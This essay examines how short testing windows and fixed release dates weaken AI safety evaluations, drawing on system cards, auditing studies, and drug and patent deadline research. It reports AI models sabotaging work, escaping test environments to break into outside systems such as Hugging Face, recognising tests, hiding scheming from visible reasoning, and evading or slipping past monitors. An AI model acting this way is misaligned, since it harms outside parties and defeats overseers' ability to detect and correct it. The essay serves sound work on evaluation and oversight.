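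Reading the results is harder to automate. In a test at Anthropic, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and added two harmless versions for comparison. An automated auditor, itself an AI model, invented situations and simulated the user and the tools, producing about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who did not know which models were the saboteurs then had two hours to identify them, and he classified all five models correctly.

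The automated auditor's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had scored most of the incriminating transcripts correctly, but averaging hid those scores among thousands of others, many of them for transcripts that showed other odd behaviour. The researcher caught the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

This result supports a fast audit in which a machine ranks the transcripts and an expert reads the worst ones. However, the team had not trained the saboteurs to hide, and the researcher knew he was looking for sabotage. Catching three saboteurs out of three is also weak evidence of a high detection probability, because a method that catches only 37% of saboteurs would catch three in a row about 5% of the time.

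Designing new tests is even harder to speed up. In four cybersecurity exercises, Claude models broke into real outside systems after a configuration error had connected the exercises to the internet. Anthropic later wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real. Running the existing tests on faster machines would not have covered that case.

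Once Anthropic knew what to look for, automation let it search more transcripts than any human team could. It scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. But an earlier automated search had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, and the fourth incident was discovered only when staff were assembling material for METR.

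Automation can also leave people with a lot of work. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, planned to spend two days investigating at OpenAI and stayed for six. They had AI agents do much of the analysis, at a cost of roughly $400,000, but these were often unreliable.

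More automated runs don't help if the auditor has a blind spot. *ANCHOR* (2026) reports that existing automated auditors either refuse to play a malicious user seeking catastrophic harm or fail to draw harmful work out of the model. They therefore underestimate risk. Charnock and colleagues describe another case, in which Anthropic's automated alignment tests detected no severe misalignment in a checkpoint that was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

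Sometimes the model under test helps to run the tests. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 system card*, staff used Opus 4.6 to debug its own evaluation software and analyse results "under time pressure". Anthropic thought this posed little risk with this model, but warned that hurried teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. The review *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1* complains that most of the card consists of Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision.

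Automation is a good defence of a short testing window when the developer can answer the question with existing tests and people have time to read the most suspicious results. To show this, the developer would have to publish which tests were new, how many transcripts people read and how often its automated methods catch planted flaws. It could measure that catch rate on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with deliberately hidden behaviours, announced on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*.

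### More people for fewer days

Ten people working for three days put in 30 person-days, as do three people working for ten days. In the January 2026 paper on external access, Charnock and colleagues link longer access to better evaluations, assuming that staffing stays constant and each extra day therefore adds expert hours. This assumption is reasonable for an evaluator with a fixed team, but it leaves open whether a larger team could make up for a shorter window.

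Suppose, for example, that set-up takes one day, whatever the size of the team. The evaluators then work in rounds. In each round, the model runs for a day, and then people spend six person-days reading the transcripts and revising the test before the next run can start. The example favours large teams by assuming that they can divide the reading perfectly.

| Team | Window | Person-days available | Length of one round | Rounds completed |
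|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | 3 days | 30 | 1.6 days | 1 |
| 3 people | 10 days | 30 | 3 days | 3 |
| 100 people | 3 days | 300 | 1.06 days | 1 |
| 10 people | 10 days | 100 | 1.6 days | 5 |

The three people can revise their test twice and see the effect each time. The ten people run out of time before their second run ends, so they never find out whether their first revision worked, and the same would be true of a hundred people.

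Extra people help more when the work divides into separate pieces. Ten specialists could examine biology, hacking and deception at the same time, and would probably notice things that three generalists would miss. But if everyone has to wait a day for set-up, the team of ten loses ten person-days, while the team of three loses three.

Long tasks make the limit more severe. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. Two 34-hour runs, one after the other, would take 68 of the 72 hours in a three-day window. Even working around the clock, evaluators would have only four hours to study the first run before starting the second, and no time to study the second. They could run many copies at once, but then they couldn't use what they learned from one run to plan another.

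Testers also need time to understand what they are testing. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents. Charnock and colleagues recount that METR said some of the weaknesses would have been "highly non-obvious" without specific technical knowledge of the company's infrastructure. Fifteen people could have put in the same total hours in one day, but they would all have spent that day learning how the systems worked.

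A larger team can therefore make up for missing days if its members already know the system, have their tests ready and can work independently. To support this defence, a developer or evaluator would have to publish the number of testers, their hours and expertise, the length of the longest run, and how often they revised a test after seeing its results. SecureBio's report that three biologists spent about 22 hours questioning GPT-5.5 is a start because it gives a measure of effort as well as the dates of access.

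### Testing earlier checkpoints

Testing during training can give evaluators months with a model before the final version exists. In the Financial Times' 2025 report, a former OpenAI employee called it bad practice to test one version and release another, while the company said the two were nearly identical. City AM reports that OpenAI defended its testing as "near final", which is a weaker claim because a checkpoint saved shortly before the final model can still behave differently from it.

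Testing an early checkpoint is useful even when it differs from the final model. Evaluators can finish their set-up and repair faulty tests early, which leaves more of the final days for testing the final model. An early checkpoint can also show signs of a problem that are no longer visible in the final model. Charnock and colleagues report that during one part of the training of OpenAI's o3, the rate at which the model mentioned being in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. They add that signs of scheming, in which a model appears to follow instructions while pursuing another goal, can increase during training and then disappear from the model's visible reasoning.

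The o3 figures also show why a finding that an early checkpoint is safe may not hold for the released model. An evaluator who tested the early checkpoint would have seen a model that rarely mentioned tests, and might have relied too heavily on its good behaviour when judging the later model.

Anthropic dealt with part of this problem when it tested Opus 4.6. It evaluated several snapshots, including some without safety training, and found that some did better on tests related to weapons and others on hacking or autonomous work. It then used the highest score any snapshot reached. This is a cautious way to assess dangerous abilities, because a low score in the final run doesn't override a high score from an earlier one. But it won't reveal an ability that emerges after the last thorough test.

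To show that two checkpoints are nearly identical, a developer would have to describe the training between them and publish results for both on the same tests of ability and behaviour. Those tests need many repeats. If the tested checkpoint fails in 1% of trials and the released model in 2%, evaluators would need about 2,300 trials on each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. With 100 trials on each, they would expect one failure from the tested checkpoint and two from the released model, a difference they could not distinguish from chance.

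A matching average would not be enough, because the models could differ on the few tasks that matter most. The most convincing evidence would come from an external evaluator who tested the early checkpoint thoroughly and then repeated the most important tests on the final one. This need not delay a release much. Developers can give evaluators access to checkpoints during training, as Charnock and colleagues point out, so only the repeat tests would have to wait for the final model.

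### Small updates

Before testing, a model that differs little from a thoroughly studied one is less likely to have a new serious flaw. But small risks add up over a series of releases. If each release has an independent 2% chance of introducing a serious flaw, the chance that at least one of ten releases does so is about 18%.

Abilities also build up over successive releases. The Opus 4.6 card gives scores for three Claude models that Anthropic released between September 2025 and February 2026.

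| Test | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 77.2% | 80.9% | 80.8% |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 61.4% | 66.3% | 72.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (working by typed commands) | 51.0% | 59.8% | 65.4% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (solving unfamiliar puzzles) | 13.6% | 37.6% | 68.8% |

Opus 4.6 scored no higher than Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench. On ARC-AGI-2, it scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.5 and five times as high as Sonnet 4.5, which had come out about four months earlier. Sonnet models are smaller than Opus models, which may explain part of the increase from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5. Neither benchmark measures danger directly, but the results show that a developer could call the same update small or large depending on which score it chose.

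In its *Claude Opus 4.8 system card*, Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.8 was no more capable than Claude Mythos Preview, the company's most capable model, although without safeguards Opus 4.8 did somewhat better than its predecessor on most hacking tests. If evaluators had tested Mythos Preview thoroughly, that conclusion would justify lighter testing of Opus 4.8's capabilities, but not of its behavior, because a less capable model can be more reckless.

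Behaviour can change sharply between closely related versions. OpenAI explained that in its sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, a signal based on user feedback weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping flattery in check (FXStreet, *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT*, 2025). In a simulated hacking exercise based on real incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts real behaviour. Even so, an update that can improve behaviour this much could also make it much worse.

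The argument that a small update needs less testing is strongest when a developer has changed little in training and compares the new model with the last one that was fully tested. If the developer compares it only with the previous release, a long series of minor updates could go out without a full test. Readers would need to know which model was last fully tested, what the developer has changed since then, and how much scores for both ability and behaviour have changed.

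### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer first gives a model to a limited group, watches how they use it and widens access if nothing serious goes wrong. Limiting access can greatly reduce the expected harm from a flaw that a hurried test missed, because fewer people can encounter or exploit it. It does not make the original finding any stronger, because the chance that the flaw exists on launch day is the same however many people have access.

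The first stage can produce new evidence if the developer uses it for further testing, as with SecureBio's late test of GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards. Ordinary use by the first customers can also expose flaws, though these customers may never try what a determined attacker would.

OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 in 2019, publishing part of the model first and the full version months later. It has since argued that its worries about misuse were overblown, and a former head of policy, Miles Brundage, has accused it of rewriting its history, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI safety* (2025). Even if OpenAI is right, it learned this from what happened after the release, which doesn't make the tests it ran beforehand any more thorough.

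A developer can respond to a flaw that testing missed only if its monitoring detects the resulting behaviour. Anthropic checked whether its newer protections would have caught three of its four incidents. The filters on Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked all three, and those in Anthropic's coding product would have blocked two. A separate monitor that reviews a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it treated the setting as simulated, as the model had claimed.

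Monitoring can also fail because it doesn't cover the relevant activity. METR found that Anthropic's internal system missed work that one agent had handed to another, and OpenAI's monitors of model reasoning were not running on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack, according to Charnock and colleagues. Both cases concerned internal use, and customer systems may have better coverage. The Hugging Face attack also shows that limiting customer access can't prevent every harm, since a model can attack outside systems while the developer is still testing it.

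Staged release works as a defence when the first group is small, monitoring would catch the kind of flaw testers may have missed, and the developer can withdraw the model quickly. To show that it meets these conditions, the developer would have to publish who has access, how much of their activity it monitors, how often the monitors catch planted misbehaviour, and what would make it stop the rollout. The defence fails for a model that people can download and run themselves, because the developer can't recall the copies.

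## How a fixed release date affects honest testers

Suppose two teams test the same model for ten working days. The first team's company will set a release date after reading the results. The second team's company has already announced a launch for day eleven. The teams are equally skilled and honest, and both report finding no serious danger. The second report can deserve less trust, but a reader who knows only the length of the testing window would trust both equally.

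A fixed release date hardly matters if testing goes smoothly, because a team can run the tests it planned, get clear results and finish on time. It matters when a test crashes, a score lands close to the danger threshold or a transcript looks odd. A team without a fixed date can take another week to find out why, while a team with one has to decide with the evidence it has. A model with a serious flaw is more likely to produce such surprises, so a fixed date does the most harm when the model is dangerous.

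A fixed date can lower the detection probability, D, if the team drops tests that would have exposed a flaw. It can also raise the misreading rate, r, the chance that people report a pass when the tests have exposed a flaw. Testers report a flaw only if the tests expose it and they recognise it, which has probability D(1 − r).

The table applies this to the earlier example of 1,000 models, 200 of which have a serious flaw. All the inputs are made up for illustration, including the 57%, which is the value of D after ten days.

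| Team | D | r | Flawed models that pass | Chance of a flaw after a reported pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fixed date | 57% | 0% | 86 | 9.7% |
| Launch on day eleven, same tests | 57% | 20% | 109 | 12.0% |
| Launch on day eleven, hardest tests dropped | 45% | 20% | 128 | 13.8% |

On the illustrative curve, an unhurried team would reduce the risk to 13.8% in about six days. The second team worked all ten days, but in this example it lost the equivalent of four days' testing because of the launch date.

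### How a flaw gets past careful people

A fixed release date affects which tests a team plans from the start. Suppose a new test takes six days to build and may not work, while several old tests take a day each. A team that can delay the release can start the new test and ask for more time if it fails. A team with a fixed date might end up with nothing to report, so it sensibly picks the old tests. An outside evaluator can decline to give an assessment, as Apollo did with Claude Opus 4.6, but a developer's own team has to deliver something by launch day.

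Old tests may no longer be informative. Anthropic wrote in the Opus 4.6 system card that the model had saturated all of the company's current hacking tests, so the tests could no longer track progress. On one set, the model solved nearly every task when it had 30 attempts at each. Anthropic said it was investing in harder tests and didn't blame the release schedule for the lack of them. But the review *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1* points out that even Anthropic now releases models only a month or two apart, which leaves little time to build new tests.

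A fixed release date can influence people's judgement more when results are unclear. An alarming result just before a launch could force a delay, so the team checks it for mistakes. A reassuring result requires no action, so the team is less likely to check it. Suppose a team reads five borderline results as alarming and five as reassuring, with one mistake in each group. If it has time to recheck only the alarming ones, it will correctly dismiss the false alarm but won't discover the missed danger. The remaining mistake favours release, even though nobody acted unreasonably.

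Anthropic had to make a judgement of this kind about Opus 4.6. Its rules require extra protections for a model that could fully automate the work of one of its entry-level remote researchers. Opus 4.6's scores had roughly reached the level above which Anthropic could no longer rule this out from tests alone. The company therefore relied mainly on impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks and on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could do the job with current or near-future methods, though some thought powerful enough supporting software would bring it close.

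Anthropic doesn't suggest that the launch date influenced these answers, and a separate internal team reviewed and criticised the findings before the company's leaders decided. But schedule pressure can influence an opinion more easily than a test score, and outsiders can't repeat the survey.

Broken tests can go unnoticed for the same reason as misread results. A fault that makes a model look dangerous gets investigated because it threatens the launch, but people have less reason to question one that gives them the safe result they hoped for. For example, a network failure might cut off a hacking exercise halfway and lead the software to record that the model failed to break in. Someone would have to read the transcript to notice the error, and teams read fewer transcripts when they are short of time.

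A team may also stop testing at the first pass. Suppose a flawed model fails a test, the team adjusts it and tries again, and the adjustments do nothing. If the test catches the flaw 57% of the time and the tries are independent, the model will pass at least once in three tries 81% of the time. Real tries are rarely independent, so the true figure would usually be lower. The team could truthfully report that the final version had passed, and a reader who didn't know about the failures would be misled.

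The same thing can happen with elicitation if testers stop looking for better methods once a score is low enough to seem safe. In one of Anthropic's automated tests, Opus 4.6 did more than twice as well with experimental supporting software as with the standard version, so a team that stopped after the standard run would have underestimated the model.

If the second team finds a flaw on day nine, its company can delay the launch, release the model anyway or make a quick fix and release it without a full retest. It might also have an older version to release instead, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The quick fix is tempting because it looks responsible, but the earlier clean results then come from a model that customers won't get. Testers also have less reason to look for a new problem on day nine if they expect that nobody will have time to fix it.

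The pressure on testers depends on how hard the release date is to move. A company can quietly change a date in an internal calendar. It is harder to change a date that customers and competitors know about, or one for which staff have already received party invitations, as happened with GPT-4o. Testers at a company that has stopped launches before have better reason to believe that a bad result would affect the release decision.

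### A model that helped to repair its own tests

Under time pressure, Anthropic's staff used Opus 4.6 "extensively", through the company's coding tool Claude Code, to debug tests of the model itself. The company warned that a misaligned model, meaning one with harmful goals of its own, could influence the systems that measure its abilities.

Anthropic gave two reasons for thinking that this was not a significant risk with Opus 4.6. It believes its standard training is unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals, and it found no evidence of them in Opus 4.6. Only the second reason depends, at least in part, on tests of this model, and the disclosure doesn't specify which tests the model helped to repair. If Opus 4.6 worked on the alignment tests, its clean results on them would be weaker evidence that Anthropic could trust it with that work.

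A model without harmful goals can still spoil a test. Suppose many runs of a hacking exercise crash, and the model writes a fix that counts every crashed run as a failed attack. The error messages disappear, the danger score falls, and the test appears to work to a tired engineer. Anthropic's warning about staff accepting code changes they don't fully understand applies here too. But a good coding model may also find faults that staff would have missed in the time they had. To judge which effect was larger, a reader would need to know how many changes the model made and how many a person checked.

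Anthropic expects the problem to grow as models become more capable and timelines stay short, and says it is developing ways to reduce it. Testers could check each repaired test with little extra work by running it on a positive control, a model with a known dangerous ability. If the repair was hiding successful attacks, that model would look harmless too, and the team would know that something was wrong with the test.

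### Drug approvals just before a deadline

Nobody has measured how much a launch date distorts AI testing, but researchers have studied deadlines in drug approval. Under a 1992 US law, drug companies pay fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return aims to review nine in ten applications by a deadline. Reviewers have six months for priority drugs. For other drugs, they had twelve months at first and ten from 1997. If the FDA missed its targets, it could lose tens of millions of dollars for staff.

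Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs approved shortly before a deadline had more safety problems later. FDA officials challenged the work. Carpenter admitted mistakes in the data and corrected the figures, but stood by the conclusion, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Revised study still finds FDA approval rush may cause harm*. In the corrected data, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 others.

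Those percentages amount to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. These numbers are so small that if three of the 13 drugs belonged in the other group, the difference would no longer be statistically significant by the usual standard.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) returned to the question with more years of data in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. They first examined the timing of 1,034 approvals between 1950 and 2008. Once the deadlines existed, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in month six as in month four. By month eight, the rate had fallen by a factor of nearly twelve. Before the law, there was no such surge in month six.

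They then took 337 drugs from the deadline period and compared those the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with the rest. They adjusted for the disease, the year, the drug's novelty and priority, and the company's experience. The ranges in the table were calculated from the published standard errors, and the safety alerts cover only 247 drugs.

| Later event | Drugs approved just before a deadline, compared with others | 95% range |
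|---|---|---|
| New "black-box" warning, the most prominent kind on a label | 3.3 times the odds | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.9 times the odds | 1.5 to 32 |
| Safety alerts | 1.7 times as many | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| End of sales of one form of the drug | 1.5 times the odds | 0.8 to 2.9 |

All four estimates point the same way, but the ranges are wide. Deadlines might have made withdrawals slightly more common or vastly more common.

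Carpenter and colleagues suspect the damage occurs at the end of a review, when the agency consults outside advisers and settles the label that tells doctors about doses and dangers. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff complained of a rush to finish labels. Drugs approved near a deadline also seemed less likely to go before an advisory committee, though only one of two statistical models clearly supported this. The researchers didn't test the explanation directly.

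Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, argue that the 2012 study contains several clear data errors and does not adjust for other obvious differences between the drugs. After correcting the data and adjusting for those differences, they found the link "neither robust nor statistically significant". Neither side was independent of the earlier dispute, because Lanthier and Nardinelli had signed the 2008 challenge and Carpenter was defending his own earlier finding. The result depends on the choice of data and adjustments, so these studies make harm from the FDA's deadlines plausible but do not establish it.

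### Deadlines that nobody enforces

AI launch dates have no legal force, so informal deadlines are a closer comparison than legal ones. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, studied when regulators in the United States, Europe and East Asia approved drugs. December had 18.64% of approvals, more than double the average for other months. The researchers knew of no country that formally judged its regulators on their year-end output. Approvals also bunched at the end of each month and before national holidays.

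Drugs approved in December later had about 20% more reported adverse effects. The European estimate is statistically strong, while the American one narrowly misses the usual standard for significance. Drugs that the FDA approved in the week before Thanksgiving also had more reported adverse effects, but drugs that European regulators approved that week did not. This fits the idea of a rush before a holiday, since Thanksgiving gave European regulators no reason to hurry.

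Cohen and colleagues tested whether December drugs were riskier to begin with, and found no difference in novelty between them and other drugs. US drugs that should have come up for a decision in December, based on their application dates, had no more reported adverse effects than the rest. The extra adverse effects were therefore associated with when regulators made the decision, not with when companies had applied. December drugs also had more reported adverse effects when regulators approved a larger share of the year's drugs that month. In the United States, a rise of nine percentage points in that share was associated with 10% more reported adverse effects per December drug.

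Cohen and colleagues think hurried regulators lean towards approving drugs rather than rejecting them because people notice approvals at once and count them as output, while harm may take years to appear. Companies and patients also complain about rejections, but few people complain about an approval on the day it is granted. Similar pressures apply to an AI launch. Customers and investors will notice a delay immediately, but a flaw that testers missed may not surface for months.

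### Patent examiners with less time

The evidence from patents is much larger, though it is more about shorter reviews than fixed dates. US patent examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application, and each promotion cuts their allotted time by 10–15%. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman used more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012 to follow individual examiners through their promotions.

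The study follows the same examiners throughout, so a naturally lenient examiner doesn't distort the comparison. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so promoted examiners shouldn't receive better ones. Some pay rises come with no cut in time, which helps separate the effect of time from that of seniority.

As an examiner's allotted time fell by about half, the share of applications granted rose by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points. Examiners searched less for earlier inventions and rejected fewer applications for being obvious, which takes especially long to establish because the examiner may have to piece together several earlier documents. To judge the quality of the extra patents, Frakes and Wasserman checked how the same inventions fared in Europe and Japan, where patent offices apply similar rules but spend more on each application. Inventions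 approved by examiners who had less time were less successful there.

The mistakes go in one direction because the law requires examiners to grant an application unless they can give a reason to reject it. Granting is also less work, since it needs almost no written justification. A fixed launch date creates a similar default, because the model is released unless somebody gives a reason to stop it. Testers who find a danger have to reproduce it, document it and defend it to colleagues who are ready to launch, while those who find nothing can report that in one line of a table.

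A developer can write its rules to reverse this default. Anthropic's rules for Opus 4.6 required it to rule out the higher danger thresholds, so a lack of evidence should have counted against the model. Anthropic admitted that the case for ruling out the higher threshold for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons was "less clear" than it would have liked, but still concluded that the model fell below the threshold. A requirement to rule something out gives less protection if the developer can meet it while substantial doubt remains.

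### How well the comparison holds for AI

The drug and patent studies show how reviewers outside the applicant's company behaved. The developer's own staff do most AI testing before release, and the pressure on them could be stronger because they know what their colleagues hope to hear and their employer gains from an early launch. But a developer can move its own release date, whereas the FDA answered to Congress and risked its funding if it missed deadlines.

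Drug reviewers also start with evidence that already exists, because companies apply for approval only after running human trials, which usually last five to ten years. An FDA deadline can rush the reviewers' reading of the evidence but not its collection. AI testers often have to build, run and interpret a test before the deadline, which can damage both the evidence and their judgement of it. In this respect, the drug studies may understate the problem for AI.

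The drug studies support the inference that honest reviewers tend to approve too much when time runs short and approval is the easy option, but they don't establish how large the effect is in AI testing. Researchers could count warnings, withdrawals and adverse effects for hundreds of drugs over many years. Developers have released far fewer leading AI models, and outsiders rarely know when a company fixed a launch date or how many serious flaws emerged afterwards. Even with the drug data, competent researchers disagree about whether the legal deadlines did harm. It would be wrong, for example, to use the 20% from the December study as the misreading rate in AI testing.

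### When time pressure does no harm

Deadlines also got drugs to patients sooner, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that this benefit may have outweighed the harm. Cohen and colleagues add that if regulators were generally too cautious, a laxer review could have been an improvement, although that wouldn't justify being lax only in December. A team with no release date isn't necessarily more careful, since it may put off the difficult work or spend its ten days on tests that don't matter.

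A 2011 reform at the US patent office shows that people can work faster without making more mistakes. Examiners have to meet a quota every two weeks, and the reform added bonuses that depended on how long applications had been waiting, measured daily. *Deadlines Versus Continuous Incentives* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2024) found that the rush before each deadline almost disappeared and waiting times fell a great deal, with no corresponding loss of accuracy. The analysis drew on more than 7 million applications, according to *Deadline Effects on Productivity*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research.

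The reform increased the pressure to be quick but spread it over the whole fortnight. This suggests that hurry doesn't always make reviews worse, and that much of the trouble comes from work piling up before a single date. An AI developer could copy the reform by requiring test results at regular points during training, so that less work remained for the last week.

Examiners can also correct rushed work before it takes effect, which a launch team may be unable to do. *Procrastination in the Workplace* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2016), an earlier study of the same office, found that examiners finished nearly half of their first reports immediately before a deadline. The main harm was delay, because the rushed reports needed revision in later rounds. The applicant usually replies to the first report, and the examiner then reviews the application again before any patent is granted. An AI developer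 that finds a mistake in the next round of testing may already have released the model.

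## How large the discount should be

Working out the discount takes both the detection probability, D, and the misreading rate, r. The tests miss a flaw with probability 1 − D. They expose a flaw that people still report as a pass with probability Dr. Adding the two gives:

chance that a flawed model is reported clean = (1 − D) + Dr

This sum replaces 1 − D in the earlier formula, where p is the chance of a serious flaw before testing:

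chance of a flaw after a reported pass = p(1 − D + Dr) / (p(1 − D + Dr) + 1 − p)

The table uses the earlier invented example of 1,000 models, 200 of them flawed, so p is 20%. The values of D come from the same illustrative curve as before.

| Working days | D | Flawed models exposed | Chance of a flaw after a pass, r = 0 | The same, r = 20% | The same, r = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.6% | 21 | 18.3% | 18.6% | 19.1% |
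| 10 | 56.9% | 114 | 9.7% | 12.0% | 15.2% |
| 20 | 80.5% | 161 | 4.6% | 8.2% | 13.0% |

We treat 20 working days of testing without misreading as a full, unhurried test, which leaves a 4.6% chance of a flaw. The discount for any other test is the chance of a flaw it leaves, minus 4.6%. For a three-day test with 20% misreading, the discount is about 14 percentage points, nearly all of it due to the shorter testing time. For a 20-day test with the same misreading rate, it is about 3.5 points, all due to misreading.

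### When honesty makes little difference

Misreading can only affect flaws that the tests have exposed. In three days the tests expose 21 of the 200 flawed models, so a team that misreads a fifth of those results passes about four additional flawed models. In 20 days the tests expose 161, and the same rate of misreading adds about 32.

When a test is very weak, the tester's honesty adds little. Even if a company's staff are scrupulous, three days of testing still leaves the chance of a flaw above 18%. How people read the results matters more as the test improves. If a test exposed every flaw but people misread a fifth of what it exposed, the chance of a flaw would be 4.8%, slightly worse than after 20 days of imperfect testing without misreading.

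Honesty can still matter a great deal for the rest of the evidence. If p is low because the developer reported good results from months of earlier work, a reader has to trust those reports too.

### Counting each worry once

The misreading rate, r, has an honest part and a dishonest part. Suppose tests expose 100 flaws. Hurried staff wrongly dismiss 15 of them as broken tests or false alarms, and managers knowingly hide another five, so r is 20%. Both parts count equally in the formula, but they need different evidence. A fixed release date and many borderline results justify raising the honest part, but to raise the dishonest part, a reader needs some sign that people knew of a danger and hid it.

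A reader can easily count the same problem twice. Say a ten-day test would expose 57% of flaws if somebody read all the transcripts, but a hurried team leaves unread a fifth of the transcripts that reveal flaws. The reader can treat this as a weaker test and lower D to 45.5%, or treat it as misreading and set r to 20%. Either way, the chance of a flaw after a pass is 12.0%. Making both changes counts the unread transcripts twice and wrongly raises that chance to 13.7%.

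A short testing window is a reason to lower D. It is a reason to raise r as well only if it had a second effect, such as leaving the people deciding on release no time to study the results. A general feeling that the launch was rushed does not justify a further discount, because the inputs already account for the rush.

### Reading a system card

Seven questions cover most of what a reader needs from a system card and the evaluators' own reports.

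| Question | Input it affects | What to assume if there is no answer |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly does the developer claim? | Sets which flaw p, D and r refer to | The narrowest claim the tests support |
| How long was the testing window? | D | Somewhere between 3 and 10 working days |
| Who tested, and which tests were new? | D | A small team that mostly reused old tests |
| Which version did they test? | D | A checkpoint from before the final changes |
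| What did the evaluators say they could not show? | D, sometimes r | Nothing, until their own reports have been checked |
| How new is the model? | p | As new as its largest jump in score suggests |
| Could a bad result have stopped the launch? | r | A date that was hard to move, but not impossible |

People tend to overstate this claim when they repeat it, so its exact wording matters. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI representatives said that GPT-6 Astra did not exceed the scope of its tasks in any security evaluation. The results in the system card are more mixed, since Astra attacked outside targets in some of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated exercises.

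A developer's summary can also leave out the limits of a safety finding. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol", which compares it with one earlier model but doesn't claim that it is safe. The paragraph omits that Astra often recognises tests, although the same paragraph in the full system card includes this. The card's change log shows that OpenAI expanded its account of the limits on September 9, six days after the release, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Anyone who relied on the launch-day text can check the log for changes.

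In the same update, OpenAI clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training the model. This matters for D because a test that already existed may have influenced the training, and the model may then do better on that test than on others. To guard against this, OpenAI took half of its fixed set of jailbreak prompts from an automated attacker whose prompts it had not used in training.

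It is hard to tell from a company's rules whether a bad result could have stopped the launch. A record of launches the company has stopped is better evidence. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that such policies usually include conditions for halting development, so having them hardly distinguishes one company from another. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from releasing a model that reaches the "High" level until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, but the company's leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, subject to oversight by a board committee.

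Many of these answers will be missing, so it makes sense to run the calculation with a good value and a bad one and see whether the difference matters. With p at 20% and no misreading, if the length of the testing window is unknown, the remaining chance of a flaw might be between 9.7% (ten days) and 18.3% (three days). That uncertainty doesn't matter to someone who would use the model at either figure, but someone who needs the chance to be below 10% can't rely on the finding until the developer or the evaluator publishes the dates.

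Silence should count against a developer mainly when the information would be easy to give, as with dates and staff numbers, or when the developer gave it for earlier models and then stopped. Silence is weaker evidence when the details might help an attacker.

### GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6

Much of what a reader would want to know about these two launches is on record. The probabilities themselves are not.

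| Question | GPT-4o, May 2024 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Known: no catastrophic risk at the "high" level | Known: below the higher thresholds for weapons and for automated research |
| Window | Known: about a week for the final tests | Known: three working days and one week for two government bodies. Guess: the time Anthropic's own staff had |
| Staff and new tests | Known: rehearsed tests and evaluators booked in advance | Known: the model had saturated the hacking tests |
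| Version | Known: the final model, after tests on an earlier one | Known: several snapshots, with the highest score used |
| Caveats | Known: little time for the advisory group | Known: the case on weapons was "less clear" than Anthropic wanted |
| Novelty | Known: weak at hacking. Guess: the other risks | Known: large gains on some benchmarks, none on others |
| Power to stop | Known: an older version stood ready. Guess: whether leaders would have used it | Known: an internal team criticised the findings. Guess: how movable the date was |

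For GPT-4o's risks other than persuasion, 5% is a reasonable guess for p, because even many of the staff who objected to the rush expected the model to pass. Five working days give a D of 28% on the illustrative curve, or 42% if the rehearsals had already completed the set-up. With r at 20%, which is also a guess, the chance that the model has a flaw despite passing is between 3.4% and 3.9%. A full, unhurried test would have left a 1.0% chance, so the discount is between two and three percentage points.

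If p was 20% rather than 5%, the discount grows to between 10 and 12 points. Setting r to zero in the 5% case lowers the discount by less than half a point. The discount therefore depends much less on how honestly OpenAI's staff read the results than on how dangerous the model was likely to be in the first place.

Outside red-teaming could raise D, though by less than OpenAI's description suggests. OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* reports that red-teamers had versions of GPT-4o "for several months before deployment". Only about ten weeks of that work came before the text launch, and it focused particularly on speech.

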